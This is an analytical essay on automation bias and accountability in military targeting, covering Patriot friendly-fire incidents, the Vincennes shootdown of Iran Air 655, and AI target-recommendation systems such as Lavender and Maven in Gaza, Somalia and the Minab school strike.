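John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, so the human is on the loop.

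Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies where a track is easier to misidentify. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

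That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there were no accidents, and the Army became very confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning, without success, of trouble if the Army continued on this course. The Army then cut its operators' training and used less experienced crews. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

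### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them on their radar screen. They sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

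The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong symbol for the Tornado to the criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based the criteria on missiles available anywhere in the world, so they were very broad, and a Tornado beginning its descent could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

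Other faults then removed the chances to correct the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.

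There was probably a human in the loop, and the crew followed the rules of engagement. The ministry's summary describes the crew making the decision and launching, though it does not specify the battery's mode. Kahn and colleagues also report that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the Patriot incidents.

The missing reply was weaker confirmation than it must have seemed. Patriot's computer had already classified the track as a missile partly because there was no reply. When the crew also considered the missing reply, they counted the same evidence twice. A broken transponder could explain both the missile symbol and the missing reply that appeared to confirm it.

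Broad criteria are dangerous even when a program seems very accurate. Suppose 10,000 friendly aircraft and one real anti-radiation missile pass a battery. The program recognises the missile and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of the aircraft. It still marks ten aircraft as missiles, so ten of its eleven alarms are false. A crew who knew only the 99.9 per cent figure would not know that most alarms were wrong. To decide how far to trust an alarm, they would also need to know how rare such missiles were in this war.

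The crew's training did not prepare them for that. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised recognising generic threats but gave little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to spotting false alarms. The ministry calls this crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, describes the operators as newly trained. Both may be right, since a crew can complete a course that leaves out skills they will need.

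The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This was much harder for the crew to see at the time, and waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real missile. They relied on the machine more than its accuracy warranted, but they had little else to consult. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped only if they had also had a way to check the machine's classifications.

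### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but they put their launchers on standby and could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, this changed the human's role from supervising automatic launches with the power to stop them ("on the loop") to taking an action that every launch required ("in the loop").

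In April 2003, as Hawley recounts, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found a Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

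This case fits the definition of automation bias less well than the Tornado case. The director had not yet decided to accept the machine's recommendation. The new safeguard failed because the order to ready a launcher now also approved the shot, which the director either did not know or did not remember. But the crews did trust a false track, and an Army board found that the director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. The board recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thinks the board showed hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

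After the second accident, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask for permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but if it had, troops might have died because their commanders no longer trusted a system that could have protected them.

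### What the reviews of Patriot concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the board called the system a "substantial success" that had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. The board also examined a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar.

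SpaceNews reports that the board thought Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a bigger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the difficulty of combining data from different sensors. The Tornado case suggests that these equipment problems matter at least as much as the operators' formal role. The Patriot crew probably had the power to refuse to fire, but lacked the information that would have given them a reason to.

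Hawley was more pessimistic. In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably stay vigilant under those conditions, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about people who monitor industrial plants. He argues that an inadequately trained crew turns such a machine into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. He credits the Army with accepting afterwards that Patriot can be wrong and with teaching operators to question its classifications, but says it did not substantially lengthen their training.

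Hawley says he predicted these events, so he has some stake in this explanation. But his warning dates from 1992, and an Army investigator told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. That makes his explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight, although a warning that an accident will happen one day cannot show how likely the accident was.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The airliner was 27 minutes late for a routine flight to Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

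Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft" climbing after take-off. They cite a 2018 article in *Proceedings*, a naval magazine. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) confirms that the aircraft was climbing but contradicts the claim that Aegis identified it as civilian. In it, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators could not tell an aircraft's size.

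Aegis tracked the Airbus and gave its position, course, speed, altitude and transponder signal, but the crew assigned its identity. An operator first labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later tagged it as an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. That tag then appeared on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. The screens could not display altitude in real time, so anyone checking whether the aircraft was climbing had to read the figures on a smaller console display.

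Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

| | The ship's recorded data | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which they associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending before launch, with several recalling 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
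| Speed near launch | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Type of aircraft | None determined by the system | F-14 |

A person who read the recorded data correctly would have seen an aircraft behaving like an airliner, but could not have been certain it was one. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along commercial routes. Crowe wrote that the sensor data did not clearly rule out an F-14.

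The false Mode II signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An identification supervisor had selected the Airbus on a separate device for reading transponders, but the area the device was listening to stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from there to the ship. The supervisor attributed the signal to the Airbus. In this part of the accident, the crew trusted a machine's reading too much, which complicates the usual account that they ignored their machine.

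The crew had chances to catch the mistake. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the aircraft was late and the timetable crossed a time zone. One officer saw the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, crew members judged the aircraft to be a pilgrim flight to Mecca, and the captain decided it was no threat. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight at it.

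In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending. The investigators could not fully explain the error. He may have confused the aircraft's altitude with its range, which really was falling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without looking at the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he reacted to people he considered reliable.

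Memory was also unreliable. One supervisor recalled that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, the Airbus passed through that altitude while falling towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Rogers had learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. He had earlier planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but held back because it was emitting no radar signals. The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have settled the matter,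 given the other uncertainties and the little time left. He also thought the mistaken F-14 tag had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would still have been a possible enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Crowe's view of the F-14 tag suggests an organisational cause. A less heavily censored copy of the US Department of Defense investigation shows that local instructions required ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Under that instruction, every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas began as a presumed enemy, and no Aegis reading could prove otherwise. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction.

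The armed forces investigated themselves and found nobody culpable, which is a reason for caution about their verdict on blame. Their technical findings are more credible, because they published data that contradicted what their own crew had reported.

### Two services and similar machines

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because they can do much the same things but the services use them differently.

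| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement |

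The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster. Critics said the Army's training relied on "rote drills". The Navy had several qualified sailors work to identify a track, even when the software could do it. A 1991 Navy manual warns that the transponder equipment may be malfunctioning and suggests sending aircraft to look. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army leaned towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

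That comparison has weaknesses. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* accident, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. It also advises scepticism only when there is time for it. If sailors cannot get a correct reply and have no time to look, the manual tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy, and a Patriot crew would have reached the same conclusion. The services also face different threats, and Patriot crews need more automation against ballistic missiles than a crew needs against a single aircraft.

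The Army's history is better evidence that organisation matters. In 1984 it told crews to avoid Patriot's automatic mode, but by 2002 it had made that mode the default. Both the weapon and the Army's view of how far to trust it had changed. Within weeks of the first accident in 2003, commanders added a safeguard and then withdrew the batteries' authority altogether. Crews' reliance on the machine rose and fell with these decisions, regardless of what individual operators thought of it.

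The accidents also show that people can die whether a crew trusts a machine too much or disregards it. The Tornado's crew died because operators believed a wrong symbol. On the *Vincennes*, officers believed one another over the correct figures on their consoles, which was part of the reason the passengers on Flight 655 died. Most of the *Vincennes* crew did not look at the figures or misread them, and there is little sign that they distrusted Aegis. Aegis also had not advised them that the aircraft was civilian, so this was not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

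### What accidents cannot show

An inquiry into a mistaken shootdown starts with a case where both the human and the machine failed. It does not count the wrong classifications that other crews caught or the good recommendations they followed, so nobody can calculate from such cases how often operators over-rely on a system or what share of its errors they stop.

An accident rate depends on what one counts. Hawley notes that two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, which is 18 per cent. That is a terrible record, but it covers only the occasions when Patriot fired. The rate would be far lower if it also counted every friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and left alone. Commanders need the first figure to judge how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second to judge how much danger a friendly pilot is in.

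The *Vincennes* investigation includes rare figures on ordinary performance. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Only two of those challenges went to commercial aircraft and 125 went to Iranian military aircraft, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Crews were usually good at leaving airliners alone, though most airliners flew high and did not come from Iran. This experience may have misled them about Flight 655, because the aircraft they challenged had nearly always been military.

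The causes that inquiries identify are hard to test. Investigators blamed Patriot's training for teaching crews to trust the system, but the crews who shot down nine Iraqi missiles presumably had similar training. Trust may have made both the successes and the accidents more likely. To find out, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, comparing crews who had learned different habits and faced similar radar tracks.

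Accidents provide evidence that experiments lack, because the danger was real and the operators were trained for the job. An accident can show that a particular failure is possible, and investigators can trace how it happened, although important steps may be missing from the record. The *Vincennes* tapes recorded the Airbus's altitude throughout its flight, but investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers had done at their consoles.

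## Target recommendation systems in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the US Department of Defense published recorded data that contradicted the crew's account. No government has released anything comparable about the programs that recommended targets in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. Public information about them comes mostly from anonymous officers, official denials, outside counts of the dead, and press accounts of an unpublished Pentagon review. The people behind these sources varied considerably in how much they could have known.

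They also tend to blame "AI" for strikes that could have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose an officer approves a recommendation to bomb a house, and the dead turn out to be a family. The officer may have shown automation bias and skipped a check that would have exposed the mistake. A commander may have decided weeks earlier that a weak match was good enough, or that the force could accept that many deaths. The program may have used a record that was ten years out of date. Or the headquarters may have given one officer the work of twenty. An army could train its officers to be more sceptical of software and still bomb the house for any of the last three reasons.

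### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used at least two programs to find targets in Gaza. The Gospel mainly marks buildings, and Lavender marks people. The Gospel produces potential targets so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). At one stage, Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas.

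Nearly everything known about Lavender comes from the Israeli magazine +972, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'* (2024). The officers said they had worked with such systems during the war, so they could describe their own shifts from experience. But they were anonymous, and none could speak for the whole army.

One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human". According to +972, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. That would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whose phone records resembled a fighter's.

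Officers could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but they would need 9,250 hours if a proper check takes 15 minutes. A team of 20 working eight-hour days could finish in less than two days at the faster rate and in about 58 days at the slower one. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the names officers reviewed at the faster rate, or how many led to a strike.

The Israeli military denied the central claims in a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

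The army's denial and the officers' accounts are partly compatible. A database that combines phone records with other intelligence and gives each person a score could fit both the army's description and +972's. The army said what its directives require about independent examination, while the officer described what happened on a shift. Both could be true, since the units in northern Iraq that Snook studied also had written rules that nobody followed. But the army contradicted the officers on whether Lavender's output served as a list of people to attack, and outsiders cannot settle that without seeing how names moved from Lavender to the aircraft.

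### What commanders had decided beforehand

Lavender's accuracy depended partly on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The officers told +972 that a broader definition added more names, including those of police and civil defence workers. They also said that the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time.

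An average accuracy of 90 per cent can hide a much lower accuracy among the doubtful cases. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 1,000 of them (5 per cent) wrongly. A commander lowers the threshold, and the list grows to 37,000 people, 3,700 of them (10 per cent) wrongly marked. The 17,000 extra names include 2,700 mistakes, or about 16 per cent. An officer who knows only the average will trust these names too much, even without any bias towards trusting computers.

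Commanders also set limits on how many bystanders a strike could kill. +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender had marked, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The *New York Times* later reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack that began the war, allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had usually been much lower. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its strikes were lawful.

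This is better evidence than the 20-second figure because it comes from two separate investigations, it concerns a written order rather than one officer's habits, and the army accepts part of it.

Limits of this kind can allow more civilian deaths than a program's mistakes cause. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, 100 of them aimed at men who are not militants, and each strike also kills three bystanders. The strikes kill 3,100 civilians, counting the 100 misidentified men. A perfect program would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 400 civilians. The other 2,700 would still have died in strikes on correctly identified militants, which the commander's limit allowed.

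It is also doubtful that the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name had automation bias. The officer did not overrate the machine, and seems to have known perfectly well that the review was nominal. If commanders had approved Lavender's output for general use and expected dozens of decisions a day, the officer was doing what the army asked. Gaza may be an example of the over-reliance by procedure that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warned about. (The Israeli personnel who took part in the *Black Box Warfare* experiment preferred a human analyst's advice, which also makes blind faith in computers a less likely explanation.)

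### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to build algorithms that find objects in drone video, satellite images and radar. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. Palantir's software for using the results, the Maven Smart System, combines many sources of data on one screen. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan strikes there by clicking and dragging, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

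The difference between the two matters in assigning blame. An officer can check an algorithm's label against the picture, but the Smart System also brings in records from elsewhere, such as a building's classification in a database, even if no algorithm has analysed the building.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency responsible for Maven, gave the best-known figure for the system's effect. Airwars reports him saying that a 20-person targeting team at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The team belonged to the 18th Airborne Corps, and King had studied that corps's support for Ukraine. A hundredfold saving in staff is remarkable even if the comparison favours the newer team, which it may well do, since Whitworth was praising his own agency's product. The comparison also leaves out how many of each group's targets were wrong.

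Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If 20 people had to review them all, each would review 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. He was not describing that team's workload, and the dismissals may need little review. But an army that uses the software to replace 99 per cent of its targeting staff loses most of the people who could check its output.

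Maven has also been less accurate than human analysts, correctly identifying objects roughly 60 per cent of the time against their 84 per cent, according to Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they may understate Maven's current accuracy. They are also hard to apply to a strike because they do not separate missed targets, such as a launcher under a net, from false identifications, such as a bus labelled as a launcher.

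A strike can be wrong even when the system has labelled the object correctly. In October 2019 American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's algorithm detected a nearby vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat, who was on his way home from an olive press, and two friends were inside. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim, and has not released a second review of the case.

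If this account is accurate, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to conclude that the people in it were hostile. The commander had a raid under way and might have reached the same conclusion if a soldier had spotted the car. But no soldier had, so without Maven the three men might have driven home. The account of Maven's role rests on *Project Maven*, a book the journalist Katrina Manson published seven years later, and the military has not confirmed it.

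### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has tried to measure Maven's effect over a whole campaign. With the Intercept, it compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 and the two years after. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79. Civilians were reportedly killed or injured in about one strike in seven before Maven, and in more than one in five afterwards.

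The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Before Maven, there were 0.39 deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 or so additional deaths reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike.

The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weak. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). With numbers this small, the difference in rates could easily be chance. The growth from 64 to 153 strikes is too large to be chance, but Maven is not the only possible cause.

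In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded American special forces in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes even without Maven.

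The looser rules came in about nine months before Maven, which makes the comparison harder still because the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. Airwars could learn more by splitting the four years into three periods: the old rules, the new rules without Maven, and the new rules with Maven. If strikes had already reached their later rate by the autumn of 2017, the change in rules would be the more likely cause. If they rose only after December, Maven would look more important, though the contractors and the new approval procedure might still explain the rise.

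The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars treats a report as "fair" when at least two credible sources support it and American forces were probably or certainly acting nearby. By that standard, its *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths there at between 91 and 167 over the whole campaign, while the US military has confirmed five. This gap matters less to the comparison between the two periods if Airwars applied the same standard in both and local reporting did not improve between them.

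Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which counts against advocates who promise that AI will spare civilians. Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures don't support this claim, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. The number of strikes its algorithms contributed to is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not.

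### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. KEYT, an American television station, cites Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults killed, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

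American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 by 8 April. The Pentagon investigated the school strike, and the findings reached Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, in April. An official told reporters that more time was then needed to examine failures that went back years. In October, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

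Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the review in September, based on people involved in it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what they said. Military records still listed the school site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some people at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that reduced the team's role.

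Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that Maven correctly processed a bad record, but the public has not seen the evidence.

These claims do not all deserve the same confidence.

| Claim | Who supports it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| An American strike hit the school | The UN mission, and anonymous US officials in several outlets | Strongly supported |
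| Records listed the site as military | Anonymous officials and people close to the review, in several outlets | Well supported |
| Maven recommended the site | People involved in the review, through Bloomberg | Plausible, but from one investigation |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Bloomberg | Plausible, and easy for the Pentagon to disprove |
| Some personnel trusted Maven too much | People involved in the review, through Bloomberg | Uncertain, since it is a judgement about other people's thinking |
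| A person made the final decision | David Petraeus's stated belief, and Bloomberg's description of the process | Likely, but no guide to how carefully that person checked |

Headlines have gone further than the evidence, both in blaming AI and in blaming humans. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes a review that found reliance on Maven was one contributor alongside old intelligence and reduced staffing, a much less simple conclusion than the title suggests. Semafor's headline blames humans and not AI; its sources pointed to outdated information that people had failed to correct. The same facts could support both headlines, because Maven may have recommended the school based on a record that people should have updated.

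### Could a careful officer have caught it?

If the record was wrong, an officer could have checked Maven's recommendation and still approved it. Suppose Maven recommends a site because a database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An officer who opens the database will find the same listing, so the check adds no new evidence, even though it looks like confirmation. The same was true of the missing transponder reply in the Tornado case.

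To catch the error, an officer needed a source independent of the old record. According to Semafor, satellite images showed that someone had added walls and a separate entrance, and there was public information about a school. But seeing the change required comparing new images with old ones, and reviewers with the outdated file would have had little reason to ask for that comparison. On this account, the fault was in the data, and most conscientious reviewers would have missed it.

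Other reports suggest that better information was available. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, states that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. O'Connor cites press reports of "ignored warnings". The published accounts don't establish where the note was stored. The failure to read it looks more like automation bias or haste if reviewers could open the file from the same screen than if the note was in a separate database that Maven did not use and reviewers never saw.

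Bad records can lead to deadly strikes even when no AI is involved. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location. A human staff working from the 2026 records on Iranian targets might well have proposed the school too. A *Washington Post* report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, had already attributed the strike to a probable error on the target list.

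Still, Maven may have made the error harder to catch. Bloomberg's sources said it cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. People who spent hours on a list had more chances to notice something odd, although nobody has shown that they did. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

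The number of targets is a less obvious explanation than it first seems. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 checks take 250 hours, and the American military could have found 32 people to do them in one eight-hour shift. Staff could also have reviewed fixed sites such as schools, unlike mobile launchers, days in advance, because the military had chosen when to start the war. But 15 minutes is only enough to read a file. If comparing satellite images and searching public records takes four hours per target, 1,000 checks take 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts. That work requires specialists, the people Bloomberg's sources described as cut or sidelined.

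The review of the Minab strike therefore seems to have mainly lacked people who knew how to look for a school. Ordinary reviewers might still have approved the strike if they had spent twice as long on the same outdated file.

### Which explanation fits which case

The evidence for automation bias in individuals is weaker than public debate suggests. In Gaza, the officer who reviewed each name in 20 seconds appears to have known that the review was not a real check. At Barisha, the commander drew the wrong conclusion from a correct detection. The best evidence is a second-hand claim that staff trusted Maven too much at Minab. Automation bias could still have contributed in all three places, since people who defer to a machine often do not notice that they are doing so. But an observer who sees only a quick approval of a wrong target cannot tell whether the cause was bias, orders, bad records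 or overwork.

The evidence that commanders' thresholds mattered is strongest in Gaza, where the army acknowledges changing its rules. In Somalia, these thresholds explain the rise in strikes at least as well as Maven does. They matter less at Minab, where no account suggests that a commander knew about the pupils and accepted their deaths. The UN mission nevertheless found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

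Bad data, in the form of an old record, is the leading explanation for Minab. Bad data is harder to assess in Gaza, where the equivalent problem is a wrong idea of how militants live, which a newer photograph can't correct.

Of the possible causes, the shortage of reviewers is the most likely to have its effect through the others. Steven Feldstein, a former American official who studies the subject, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review targets, so mistakes are inevitable. He also said that when software does most of the combining of intelligence, a flaw in its design can have outsized effects. A busy team would have had to trust the old record at Minab, which a team with enough time might have caught. A commander can also create the shortage by demanding more targets than the staff can review, in which case it would be correct to blame either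 the threshold or the workload.

The explanations can also combine, which a single verdict of "AI error" or "human error" hides. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended sites are civilian and were included because of old records. If specialists would catch 15 of these, ordinary reviewers five and rushed reviewers one, the same bad data would lead to 5, 15 or 19 wrongful strikes, depending on who reviews the sites. The bad data is a cause of every wrongful strike, and the decision to replace specialists with rushed reviewers is also a cause of 14 of the 19.

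### More lawful targets and less restraint

Each of these explanations assumes something went wrong. The international law scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that even AI that makes no mistakes can erode restraint by supplying commanders with more lawful targets.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and lawyers apply this test to each attack separately. If an army carries out *n* strikes, and each is expected to kill *h* civilians, the expected total is *n* × *h*. The law limits *h* relative to the military advantage of each strike, but it doesn't limit *n*. When finding targets was slow, *n* stayed low whatever the commander wanted. If a program finds ten times as many lawful targets, and the army strikes them all with half the expected deaths per strike, the expected total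 is five times as high.

Somalia is a small example of the arithmetic, since the increase in strikes there accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in deaths. The example is only partial support, because nobody has shown that all these strikes were lawful or that Maven found the targets.

Hitting more lawful targets sooner may shorten some wars and so save more civilians than the strikes kill, as a defender of the software could argue, but this has not happened in Iran, where the fighting continued into November. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted". Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. One war cannot show that a slower campaign would have done better, but it does show that an army can work through a very long list of targets without achieving its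 aims.

Civilian deaths can also rise without commanders becoming less restrained. Suppose a commander would accept one civilian death to kill an enemy brigade commander, but not to kill a courier. If software finds more brigade commanders and he strikes them all, more civilians die but his standard has not changed. His restraint has eroded if the software runs out of brigade commanders, begins to list couriers, and he starts to accept one civilian death for each of them too. Shereshevsky and Shany's worry is most serious in this second case, and a headquarters could go from the first to the second without anyone ordering it.

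Something like the second case reportedly happened in Gaza, except that commanders relaxed their standard first and software then made the new standard workable. According to +972, before the war the army reserved bombing men in their homes for senior militants. After the Hamas attack it extended the practice to all ranks, which meant identifying tens of thousands of people. Officers could not do that by hand, so the army turned to Lavender. The software may still have mattered a great deal, because without it the army could have adopted the same policy but could not have carried it out against most of the people it covered.

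### What only logs could settle

Several of these disputes concern facts that a computer may have recorded. If the Maven Smart System or Lavender logged what each user opened and when, investigators could tell most of the explanations apart.

| Explanation | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Officers had time, and a source that contradicted the recommendation, but did not open it or dismissed it |
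| Thresholds set by command | Approvals rose on every shift at once, just after an order or a setting changed |
| Bad data | Officers opened the relevant records, and the records agreed with the recommendation |
| Too few reviewers | Checks became shorter and mistakes more common on busy shifts, then recovered on quiet ones |

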